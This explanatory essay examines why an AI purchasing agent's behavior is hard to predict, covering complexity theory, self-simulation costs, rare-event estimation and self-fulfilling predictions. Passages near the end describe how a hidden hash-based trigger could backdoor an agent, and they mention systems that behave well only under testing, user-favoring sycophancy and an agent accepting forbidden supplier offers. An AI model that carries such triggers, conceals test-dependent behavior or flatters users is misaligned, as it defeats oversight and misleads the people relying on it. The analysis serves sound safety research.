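A predictor can even have built-in answers for infinitely many programs. Krumm and Müller describe a wasteful program that reads an input of $\ell$ bits, computes the $2^\ell$-th prime number and stops without output. For an input of 20 bits, it has to find the 1,048,576th prime. A predictor that recognizes the program's code can report "no output" at once. It can do the same for infinitely many variants of the program that differ only in extra, unused internal states.

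Stored answers help only with cases that someone anticipated. The company's list includes the secret offer of 40 percent off only if someone thought to add it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ sequences of 100 tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible emails among them to test.

A coarse property of behavior may also be easier to predict than the exact action, but only when something about the agent or its surroundings makes the details irrelevant. Krumm and Müller point out that astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet from Kepler's laws without tracking the planet's molecules. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's payment software blocks it from spending $5,000 or more in a week, it may be easy to predict that the agent will stay under that limit but hard to predict what it will buy. Without such a constraint, even a yes-or-no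 question can be hard to predict, since the theorem applies to Lloyd's deciders, which only answer yes or no.

### A predictor with more computing power

The theorem compares a predictor and a decider with about the same number of steps. Aaronson (2013) objects in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that the result can't stop one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, because she needs only slightly more computing power than he has. He notes that a program can simulate any $n^2$-step program in about $n^{2.0001}$ steps. For $n$ equal to one million, this is 0.14 percent more steps, ignoring constant factors. The time hierarchy theorem rules out only methods that use significantly fewer than $n^2$ steps.

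The theorem also measures time in steps rather than seconds. If Alice's computer runs twice as fast as Bob's, she can follow every step of his reasoning and still finish in about half the time. She may have to hide the prediction from Bob so that he can't defy it, and Aaronson suggests that she seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards. An agent could predict its own decisions in the same way if it had more time for the prediction than it would later have for the decision.

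Aaronson thinks the real obstacle to predicting a person may be physical, since Alice might be unable to learn enough about Bob's brain without destroying it. Developers don't have this problem with their own language models, because they can copy the weights exactly. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the forward computation in these models is deterministic. A copy given the same text and random draws should therefore make the same decision, but the company would still have to guess which emails its purchasing agent will receive.

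### Processes without shortcuts

Lloyd's theorem applies to a whole table of deciders, while what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility applies to a single process. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out where it leads is to simulate it in nearly full detail.

Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ is reducible. One could do 999 additions to get the total for $n = 1{,}000$, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives 500,500 without any of the earlier totals. Wolfram's examples of irreducible processes are cellular automata, in which a fixed rule determines each row of cells from the row before. He argues that for some of these rules, the only way to find the thousandth row is to compute the 999 rows before it.

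Wolfram didn't define computational irreducibility exactly. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed a definition using Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They call a function $f$ computationally irreducible if every efficient Turing machine that computes $f(n)$ essentially has to compute $f(1), f(2), \dots, f(n-1)$ along the way.

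If the purchasing agent's reasoning were irreducible in this sense, the company would have no shortcut for predicting that particular agent, which is a stronger conclusion than Lloyd's theorem can establish. But Krumm and Müller caution that the definition involves many choices of detail and that it is unclear how many functions satisfy it. Wolfram wrote only that he strongly suspects human brains carry out irreducible computations. For AI agents, too, irreducibility is a hypothesis that needs evidence in each case.

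### Whether a prediction has to repeat the process

Krumm and Müller ask what a successful prediction must contain, however long it takes to compute. They imagine a cook named John who sometimes makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. One evening, a machine scans his apartment, including his brain, and a computer locked in a safe predicts what he will have for breakfast. Krumm and Müller ask whether the computer could get the right answer without representing John's thoughts about his wife.

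A universal machine can reproduce the output of any program when given a description of it. One conjecture is that, for a large class of programs and most inputs, universal machines can do this only by passing through exact copies of the program's successive states. If true, this would rule out slow methods that reach the same answer without copying those states, as well as the fast shortcuts that irreducibility already rules out.

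Krumm and Müller showed that a standard textbook machine behaves in this way. It keeps a description of the program on its tape, along with the program's current state and data. It then looks up what the program would do next, updates the data and repeats. Let $C_T(x,t)$ be the complete state of program $T$ after $t$ steps on input $x$, and let $C_U$ be the state of the universal machine $U$, which starts with $x$ and a description $p_T$ of the program. Then

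$$C_T(x,t) = \varphi\big(C_U(\langle p_T, x\rangle, \tau_T(t))\big)$$

Here $\tau_T(t)$ is the time when $U$ finishes simulating step $t$, and $\varphi$ is a simple rule for reading the simulated state off the tape.

It proved much harder to state the conjecture for all universal machines. It can't hold for every program, because a universal machine can have a built-in shortcut for the wasteful prime-number program. It also depends on which reading rules $\varphi$ count as simple, and Krumm and Müller found problems in both directions:

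- If $\varphi$ may take an amount of time proportional to the length of what it reads, it can do the simulation itself. They describe a "clock" machine that does nothing except write another 1 on its tape at every step. The rule $\varphi$ could count the 1s and run program $T$ for that many steps, so the clock would count as simulating every program.
- If $\varphi$ has to be simple in an intuitive sense, it can miss a real simulation. A universal machine could simulate a program step by step while encrypting all the data except the part it was using. No simple rule could then read the program's state, although the machine had gone through every step. Krumm and Müller argue for this informally, using three assumptions that they do not prove.

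Their final version requires $\varphi$ to preserve structure, so that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the machine simulating it. They couldn't find a rigorous definition of "similar" and left the conjecture open.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle whether the purchasing agent can be predicted without repeating its reasoning. The conjecture concerns universal machines, which have to reproduce the exact output of every program. A predictor made for one agent doesn't need to work for any other, and it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. A self-model, a simpler internal description of one's own behavior, would be such a predictor. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), an earlier version of the work, also notes that the programs that need step-by-step simulation may differ from one universal machine to another,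 so the conjecture might hold without applying to a given agent on every machine.

### One forward pass and a long chain of thought

A more specific result covers how much a language model can work out before it starts to reason. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A longer text adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

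Computer scientists describe this limit with classes of problems. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in P. Researchers generally believe that P is much larger, but Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey lists whether the two are equal as an open question.

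William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single forward pass. They assume a fixed number of layers and arithmetic whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that proofs of such results usually replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and connect the circuits. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit is too. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallel design that makes these models practical to train, and expect similar limits for any model trained at massive scale.

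A chain of thought removes the limit, because each token the model writes becomes input to the next forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers with chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P. To show that transformers can solve every problem in P, they constructed one that simulates a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved along its tape. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to calculate that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

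This construction also assumes that attention is "saturated", meaning it spreads evenly over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the others. Each position can see earlier tokens but not itself, and the model uses a slightly generalized form of a standard normalization step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for transformers whose precision stays constant. With $T$ tokens of reasoning, for any polynomial $T$, such transformers can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can. Without a chain of thought, they can't solve every problem in TC⁰, because they are limited to what fixed-depth circuits can do without majority gates.

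Together, these theorems limit what a transformer can predict in one forward pass. If TC⁰ and P are different, some problem in P lies outside TC⁰, and some transformer solves it with a chain of thought of polynomial length. If that transformer could predict in a single forward pass the answer it would reach by reasoning, and be right for every input, that pass would solve the problem, which would put the problem in TC⁰. So the prediction must be wrong for some inputs, even if another transformer of this kind makes it. Predicting in a short sentence, without reasoning, doesn't help much either, because Kolaitis and Sengupta list a result showing that transformers stay within TC⁰ even if they write a number of tokens that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

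For example, the purchasing agent's rulebook might contain rules such as "if suppliers A and B are approved, then C is approved". To decide whether it can buy from supplier Z, the agent may have to derive one approval after another. Working out what follows from such rules is among the hardest problems in P, so unless TC⁰ equals P, no single forward pass can give the right answer for every possible rulebook. An agent that reasons long enough could answer correctly for all of them.

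A weaker limit holds even if TC⁰ and P are equal. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that an ordinary computer can reproduce $t$ tokens of reasoning about an input of $n$ tokens in roughly $n^2 + t^2$ steps. A chain of about $n$ tokens can therefore be reproduced in about $n^2$ steps, while a chain of $n^3$ tokens can imitate a Turing machine for $n^3$ steps. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved in $n^3$ steps but not in about $n^2$. Some transformers therefore reach decisions in about $n^3$ tokens that no transformer using only about $n$ tokens can always predict.

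These theorems are worst-case results. They guarantee that a quick prediction will fail on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or very long, and the theorems don't specify the length at which failures begin. Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that a transformer's ability to express a computation doesn't mean that training will produce it. A single forward pass may be able to predict most of a trained model's conclusions, as seemed to happen with the recall questions.

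The limit on a single pass also depends on the number of layers being fixed, but some models run the same layers several times before producing a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes this "latent thought" as another way to add sequential steps, and cites a proof that such looped models can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. A looped model might therefore predict its decision correctly without writing out any reasoning, but it would still have to run the extra steps before answering.

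## What it costs to simulate oneself in one situation, many situations or all

When the purchasing agent has no plan to read out and nobody knows a shortcut, it can still predict how it would respond to the secret offer by self-simulation, which means running its own policy on the offer and looking at the result. This requires no insight into how the agent works, but it takes about as much computation as acting.

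### One situation

A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token. Here $N$ is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights that the network uses for that token, and each of them takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Suppose the agent has 100 billion active parameters and writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, emails and tool calls before it places an order. The trajectory then takes

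$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 50{,}000 = 10^{16}$$

operations. A 20-token answer such as "I would refuse the offer and report it" takes $4 \times 10^{12}$, or 2,500 times less. An agent that simulates itself before answering does both computations.

These figures exclude the computation needed to read the prompt. Reading takes about $2N$ operations per token, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens adds $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations to both the quick answer and the simulation. The simulation then takes only about six times as much computation as the quick answer. If the agent has already read the prompt and its software has stored the results, the ratio is again about 2,500.

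One run also produces only one action. If the agent would comply 34 percent of the time, as Gemini did in the procurement study, a single run can't reveal that. The standard error of a probability $p$ estimated from $n$ independent runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the probability being estimated is $p = 0.34$, 25 runs give a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Reducing the error to 1 point takes about 2,200 runs, or $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Accurately answering a question about one situation can therefore take thousands of times as much computation as acting once.

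### Many situations

Rare failures matter when a system is used often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

Suppose the purchasing agent breaks the supplier rule in one of every 10,000 trajectories. To estimate this rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value, the company needs to see about 100 violations, which takes about a million runs. Showing only that the rate is low takes fewer runs. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of one in 10,000, this chance falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 runs. A company that sees no violations in 30,000 runs can therefore say with 95 percent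 confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, but not how far below.

| What the company wants to know | Runs | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's quick answer | 0 | $4 \times 10^{12}$ |
| One simulated decision | 1 | $10^{16}$ |
| Whether the rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 with no violations | $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| A rate of 1 in 10,000, to within 10 percent | 1 million | $10^{22}$ |
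| Whether the rate is below 1 in 10 million | 30 million with no violations | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| A rate of 1 in 10 million, to within 10 percent | 1 billion | $10^{25}$ |

At $10^{15}$ operations per second, one processor would take about four months to perform $10^{22}$ operations, and a thousand processors would take under three hours. A large developer could run this computation before a release, but it would take too long for an agent that has to answer its manager within a minute.

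### Suppliers, colleagues and software

The 50,000 tokens include only what the agent writes, but its trajectory also depends on what other people and systems send back. Suppose three suppliers each use an AI agent of the same size that reasons for just as long. Simulating all four agents takes $4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, four times as many as simulating the purchasing agent alone.

Human suppliers are harder to simulate because nobody has a copy of them to run. A language model can write an email that a supplier might send, but the real supplier may send a different one that leads to a different order. The company could simulate several replies, but ten plausible replies at each of three points in a negotiation make 1,000 possible paths, and running the agent once on each takes $10^{19}$ operations. Even then, if the guessed replies are unrealistic, the whole simulation can be misleading.

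### Answering as if one did not know

An agent that simulates itself also has to control what the simulated copy knows. When a manager asks about the secret offer, the agent learns that someone at the company is interested in how it responds, which it wouldn't learn from the supplier's email. To predict its behavior correctly, it has to work out what it would do without that knowledge.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests whether models can do this. It uses 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario was written for every combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts. Another version of each mentions neither gender nor race, to show what the model decides when the prompt actually leaves out that information.

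The two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, answered in one word. Christian and Mazor measured each answer by its log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". An increase of 1 moves an evenly split decision to 73 percent "yes". The table shows how far, on average, the models' answers were from those they gave without knowing the person's race or gender.

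| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as you would if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version without them, given later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking directly for the blind decision moved them furthest. The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but they also changed how often the models answered "yes". In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favored men. When told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favored women by more than it had favored men.

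Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which sees only that prompt. The models almost never used it without an instruction to set race and gender aside. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in 30 percent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24 percent. When asked what they would decide if they didn't know the person's race or gender, Qwen used it in 8 percent and GPT-4.1 in 35 percent. The prompts they wrote were imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left in pronouns such as "she" in 18 to 33 percent of its calls, and some calls left out the question itself.

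For the main test, Christian and Mazor therefore wrote the calls themselves. Each model saw a conversation in which it had already sent a properly edited prompt to its copy and received a "yes" or "no". Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer. This brought their decisions closer to the blind ones than any other method did, and the decisions no longer significantly favored any group. The models could use a correct self-simulation when given one, but they didn't reliably produce one themselves.

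The models seem to have failed to imagine the blind decision because a model can't disregard information already in the text it is processing. They didn't lack computation, since the real blind decision was a single word and took no more computation than the imagined one. A fresh copy never sees the information, but it still has to make the whole decision, which was quick in this study and would take $10^{16}$ operations for the purchasing agent's long trajectory.

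A model can also have the right answer and not give it. In a second experiment, the models judged 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over dirty dishes. The prompt gave both sides' accounts and labeled one side as the user's. Both models strongly tended to favor the user. Christian and Mazor again showed them the verdict of a copy that hadn't been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted this verdict 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't. They conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased, which would be a failure of sincerity rather than accuracy. However, a model that gave some weight to both the copy's verdict and its own first impression could produce the same gap.

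### Cheaper copies

A smaller model that imitates the agent would need less computation per run. Many companies already use such models to speed up text generation through speculative decoding. A small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. If the small model gives a drafted token probability $q$ and the large model gives it $p$, the software keeps the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, so the final text has exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone.

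Having a small model draft tokens for a large one saves time because the large model processes the drafted positions in parallel, but it doesn't save computation. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with probability 0.8, one pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens on average. But the large model processes five positions in that pass, so it performs about 1.5 times as many operations per token as it would without the drafts.

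To save computation, the company would have to run the small model without the checks. With 1 billion active parameters, a 50,000-token trajectory takes $10^{14}$ operations, 1 percent of the original cost. But small differences add up over a long text. If each token has an independent 80 percent chance of matching, the chance that 20 tokens in a row match is about 1 percent. For 50,000 tokens, it is

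$$0.8^{50{,}000} \approx 10^{-4846}$$

Even 99.99 percent agreement per token would give an identical trajectory less than 1 percent of the time.

The small model may not need to reproduce the large model's trajectory exactly, though. Two runs of the large model will rarely match word for word, and many different texts can lead to the same order. The small model might word its reasoning differently and still choose the cheapest approved supplier whenever the agent does. The company can check this by giving both models 1,000 past offers and comparing their choices.

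Suppose two models choose the same supplier 95 percent of the time. That may be good enough to predict ordinary orders, but it isn't good enough to measure violations that occur once in 10,000 runs. The models would disagree in about 500 of those runs, and the single violation could easily be among them.

The company could instead use the small model to choose which offers to run the full agent on. Running the small model on a million offers takes $10^{20}$ operations, and running the full agent on the 10,000 most suspicious offers takes another $10^{20}$. The total is a fiftieth of the operations needed to run the agent on all of them. However, the small model may have missed violations among the other 990,000 offers. Even if 30,000 runs of the agent on those offers produced no violations, that would only show that it breaks the rule there less than once in 10,000 runs.

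### Looking where failures are likely

Importance sampling is a more careful way to concentrate on suspicious cases. It tests some situations more often than they occur in real use, then gives those results less weight to compensate. Suppose secret discounts make up one in 1,000 of the agent's offers, the agent accepts 10 percent of them, and it never breaks the rule otherwise. It then breaks the rule on one in 10,000 offers overall. Instead of simulating a million ordinary offers, the company can simulate 900 secret discounts, find that the agent accepts about 10 percent of them, and divide that rate by 1,000. This gives the same precision with about a thousandth of the computation. But if the agent also breaks the rule in other situations, the estimate will be too low.

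A failure can also be rare because it depends on an unlikely step in the agent's reasoning, even when the email stays the same. To estimate how often this happens, Liu and colleagues generate many responses in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. They copy responses in small groups that might lead to the rare event, drop some from large, ordinary groups, and reweight the responses so that each group keeps the same total probability. The estimate is right on average however they sort the responses, but poor sorting makes it less precise.

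Liu and colleagues tested this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. For one opening about a girl and an old cabinet, about one story in 80,000 was toxic. The method was up to 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling when it sorted unfinished stories by the model's activations early on and by a toxicity score later. Using the toxicity score throughout made it less efficient than ordinary sampling, because the first few words of a story are seldom enough to predict its ending. Even with the best version, estimates from separate runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself. A 2.2-fold gain would reduce the purchasing agent's million runs to roughly half a million.

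### Estimating behavior from the weights

All these methods still run a model many times. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to estimate how often a network does something by analyzing its weights instead. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by ARC researchers Wu and Hilton, describes an early attempt with transformers of one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text of various kinds, such as strings of Spanish words, and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4 billion runs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

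Their most successful methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that would produce the token. One changed a text one token at a time, using the network's gradients (which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output) to pick promising replacements. A different method, without a search, split each final activation into two parts, treated them as independent, and recombined every first part with every second part, so the 65,536 runs provided about 4 billion artificial combinations. This did better than ordinary sampling but worse than the searches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies the same problem, notes that the two parts may be uncorrelated without being independent, which can bias the estimate.

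Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how understanding a network's structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a small risk. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while sampling until the catastrophe occurs would take about $10^{18}$.

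The group's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimate based on structure can always be at least as good as sampling. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ is a context and $x$ a random input. The principle states that every network architecture has an estimator $G$, and that every setting of the weights has a short explanation $e$, such that

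$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, e, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, and $G$ may take about as long as those runs. The explanation can be about as large as the network, and people don't have to understand it. The formula averages over contexts because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

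The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which the group hasn't defined formally. Roughly, it must not assume that the network behaves the same way on unexamined inputs as on examined ones. If it checks 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 every time, it can't conclude that the network always outputs 1 unless the explanation gives a reason. This matters when a system might behave well only on the inputs that people test.

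The principle is consistent with the proof that shortcuts are not always available, because it allows errors and requires only a method that does as well as sampling. The Alignment Research Center expects much larger reductions in computation for trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

In May 2026, the group reported a proof of one case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The proof concerns multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and passes the results through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The group chose the weights at random and estimated the network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any inputs.

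To see why this is possible, suppose a single neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. Its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 10,000 samples would give a standard error of about 0.006. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many small inputs, so the distribution of the total is close to a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's averages and correlations from those of the previous layer, and can add more detailed statistics to correct for departures from the bell curve.

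For networks of a fixed depth and width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an average squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, about $n$ times faster, when the required error is small enough and the function in each layer is a polynomial. In experiments at width 256, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked the most detailed statistics began to do worse than sampling.

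The algorithm did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near two in a million with an error of less than 30 percent. That many samples would almost never include such an event. These comparisons count operations rather than running time. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithm often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimized it for real hardware.

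### How far this is from language models

The algorithm works because the networks are random. Training creates specific relationships between neurons that the bell-curve approximation misses, and the algorithm would have to identify which ones matter. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the research group on this kind of estimation, calls the problem "remarkably hard" for trained networks.

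Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The group more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but not one with 432, despite substantial effort. The group would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the larger network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling. The purchasing agent has 100 billion active parameters, more than 200 million times as many as the 432-parameter network.

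In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that he can generate random mathematics problems and find that GPT-5.6 solves most of them, but he can't predict its success rate from how it works, so he has to run it and count the correct answers. He estimates a chance of about 10 percent that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

Even a perfect analysis of the weights would only partly predict how often a system will do something, because the weights don't determine which offers suppliers will send. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* similarly argues that we have to measure how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework rather than relationships, because we can't deduce it.

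### Any situation at all

An accurate estimate of how often something happens may not show whether it ever happens. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a combination lock that opens on exactly one combination. Someone who guesses that a random combination has no chance of opening the lock is almost exactly right, without having tried any. But the guess would be just as accurate for a lock that never opens.

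To learn whether any email would make the purchasing agent break the supplier rule, the company has to search for one. To show that one email has at most a 1 percent chance of making the agent break the rule, the company needs about 300 runs without a violation, which take $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Doing this for 10,000 emails takes $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and there are far more than 10,000 possible emails.

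A proof can sometimes replace the search, for example when the payment software rejects every order to an unapproved supplier. Most of an agent's behavior has no such guarantee.

A search can also go faster if near misses provide clues. An email that raises the chance of acceptance from 0.01 to 0.1 percent suggests where to look next, and gradient-based searches use this sort of information. But some computations give no clues, such as the cryptographic hash function SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 256 bits. It is easy to compute, but changing one letter of the text changes the output unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a given output.

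Wu and Hilton use a hash function to show that estimating the probability of an output can be easy even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. If a model outputs the 256-bit hash of its input, a random input has a chance of about $2^{-256}$ of producing any particular output, because the hash behaves like a random function. If the inputs are also 256 bits long, about 63 percent of the possible outputs should have at least one input that produces them, but there is no known practical way to tell whether a particular output is one of them.

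### A trigger the system cannot find

Someone who controls how a system is built could use this property to hide a trigger, an input that sets off a behavior the system never shows otherwise. The system might store only the hash of a secret phrase, compute the hash of part of each incoming email, and switch to the hidden behavior if the two hashes matched. A person who examined the code might notice the comparison but could not work out the phrase.

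The system would be in the same position. Suppose the purchasing agent has such a trigger and its manager asks whether any email could make it buy from an unapproved supplier. The agent could simulate itself on a billion emails and would almost certainly not find the phrase, and having a copy of its own weights wouldn't help it reverse the hash. If it knew nothing about the trigger, it could sincerely answer "no" and be wrong. It would be honest and accurate to say that it knows of no such email but can't rule one out.

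Obfuscation, rewriting a program so that its code is hard to analyze, could hide even the comparison. According to the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that an observer with limited computing power learns nothing from the code beyond what the program does on the inputs they try. If someone obfuscated a network's weights this way, analyzing them would be hopeless in the worst case. The group therefore plans to monitor training and record each structure as it forms. That could help a developer that trains its own model, but not a company that receives only the finished weights.

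This worst case requires someone's deliberate effort, and there is no reason to think that ordinary training produces cryptographic triggers. It also differs from the case of a system that behaves well only when it detects a test. Such a system might know what it would do outside the test and lie about it, whereas an agent with a hidden trigger could be completely honest.

The agent would also be right to say that it almost never breaks the rule, as long as its emails come from people who don't know the phrase. But the person who planted the trigger can send the phrase at any time, and a rate measured on ordinary emails doesn't predict how the agent will respond to it.

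## Predictions that change the behavior they describe

An agent may act differently after reading a prediction of its behavior, and the methods described so far don't account for this. Suppose the purchasing agent has to choose between two approved suppliers, A and B, and its instructions are to do the opposite of any prediction it reads. If the company tells it that it will choose A, it chooses B, and vice versa. Someone with a perfect copy of the agent could predict both responses but still couldn't correctly tell the agent which supplier it will choose.

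This prediction is self-defeating because announcing it makes it false. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because someone announces it. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

### The sealed envelope

In 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even a machine that obeys classical physics can't fully predict its own future. It would need an up-to-date description of itself, but completing that description would change the machine and leave the description out of date.

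In 1960, the brain researcher Donald MacKay made a related argument about people. Suppose a scientist works out exactly what someone's brain will do next. If the person came to believe this forecast, their brain would be in a different state, so the forecast might be wrong. The scientist could instead write a forecast that would be correct if the person believed it, but that forecast might be wrong if they didn't. MacKay concluded that there is no complete forecast that the person should accept regardless of what they already believe.

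Alice avoids this problem if she keeps her prediction of Bob's choice in a sealed envelope, as Aaronson suggested. She could also send him an encrypted prediction and withhold the key until he has chosen, which would prove that she hadn't changed it. Aaronson thinks that if she could do this reliably, it would probably change Bob's view of himself as radically as knowing the predictions in advance would.

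The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that keeping a prediction secret may not stop someone from defying it. If Bob wants to defy Alice's prediction and has the same information and computing power, he can work out the prediction himself and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that this requires both of them to finish their calculations. Alice has to work through everything Bob does, including his calculation of her prediction, and Bob has to work through everything she does, so they can't both have enough time.

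### When an AI system's prediction stays sealed

Developers can easily hide a prediction from the language model it describes. They can copy the purchasing agent's weights, ask the copy how it would respond to an offer, and store the answer where the working agent can't read it. A prediction made in one conversation is often unavailable in the next too, because a model retains nothing between conversations unless its software passes the text along.

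When an agent is asked about its behavior in the middle of its work, its answer becomes part of the text it processes when it acts, which can strongly affect what it does. When Christian and Mazor showed models a conversation containing a verdict from a copy of themselves, the models mostly adopted it. An agent that has written "I would refuse" may therefore be more likely to refuse, and a note in a memory file could have the same effect weeks later. If the developer trains the model on its answers, the policy itself may change.

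A prediction can also affect the outcome when only other people read it. Suppose the agent correctly says that it would accept a secret discount, and the company responds by blocking payments to unapproved suppliers. The agent was right about what it would have done under the old conditions, but any forecast that it would break the rule this quarter is now wrong. If a supplier learns of the answer instead, it may send the agent many secret discounts, and the forecast may come true more often.

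A prediction can't be hidden from an agent that uses it to make the decision. For example, the agent might reason, "I'd probably end up refusing this, so I won't spend time comparing prices." The same run of the same system then makes both the prediction and the decision.

### Simulating an agent that simulates itself

Suppose the agent always predicts its decision by running a copy of itself on the offer, and then takes the result into account. The copy has the same policy, so it begins by running a copy of its own, which runs another. If everything except the prediction takes $D$ operations, the total $T$ has to satisfy

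$$T = D + T$$

No finite total does, unless $D$ is zero.

The software can stop this regress by giving one copy a guess instead of a prediction. With $D = 10^{16}$ operations, an agent with five nested copies needs $6 \times 10^{16}$. But the result then depends on the guess. If the contrarian agent's innermost copy receives the guess "A", it chooses B, the next copy out chooses A, and so on. Adding one more copy reverses the final prediction, so simulating more levels never produces a stable answer.

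The guess matters less if the agent gives predictions little weight. If raising the predicted probability of a purchase by 10 percentage points changes the actual probability by only 1 point, each level reduces the effect of a bad guess tenfold, and three levels reduce it a thousandfold. But estimating a probability takes many runs. If every simulation at each level runs 100 copies, three levels take about a million runs, or $10^{22}$ operations.

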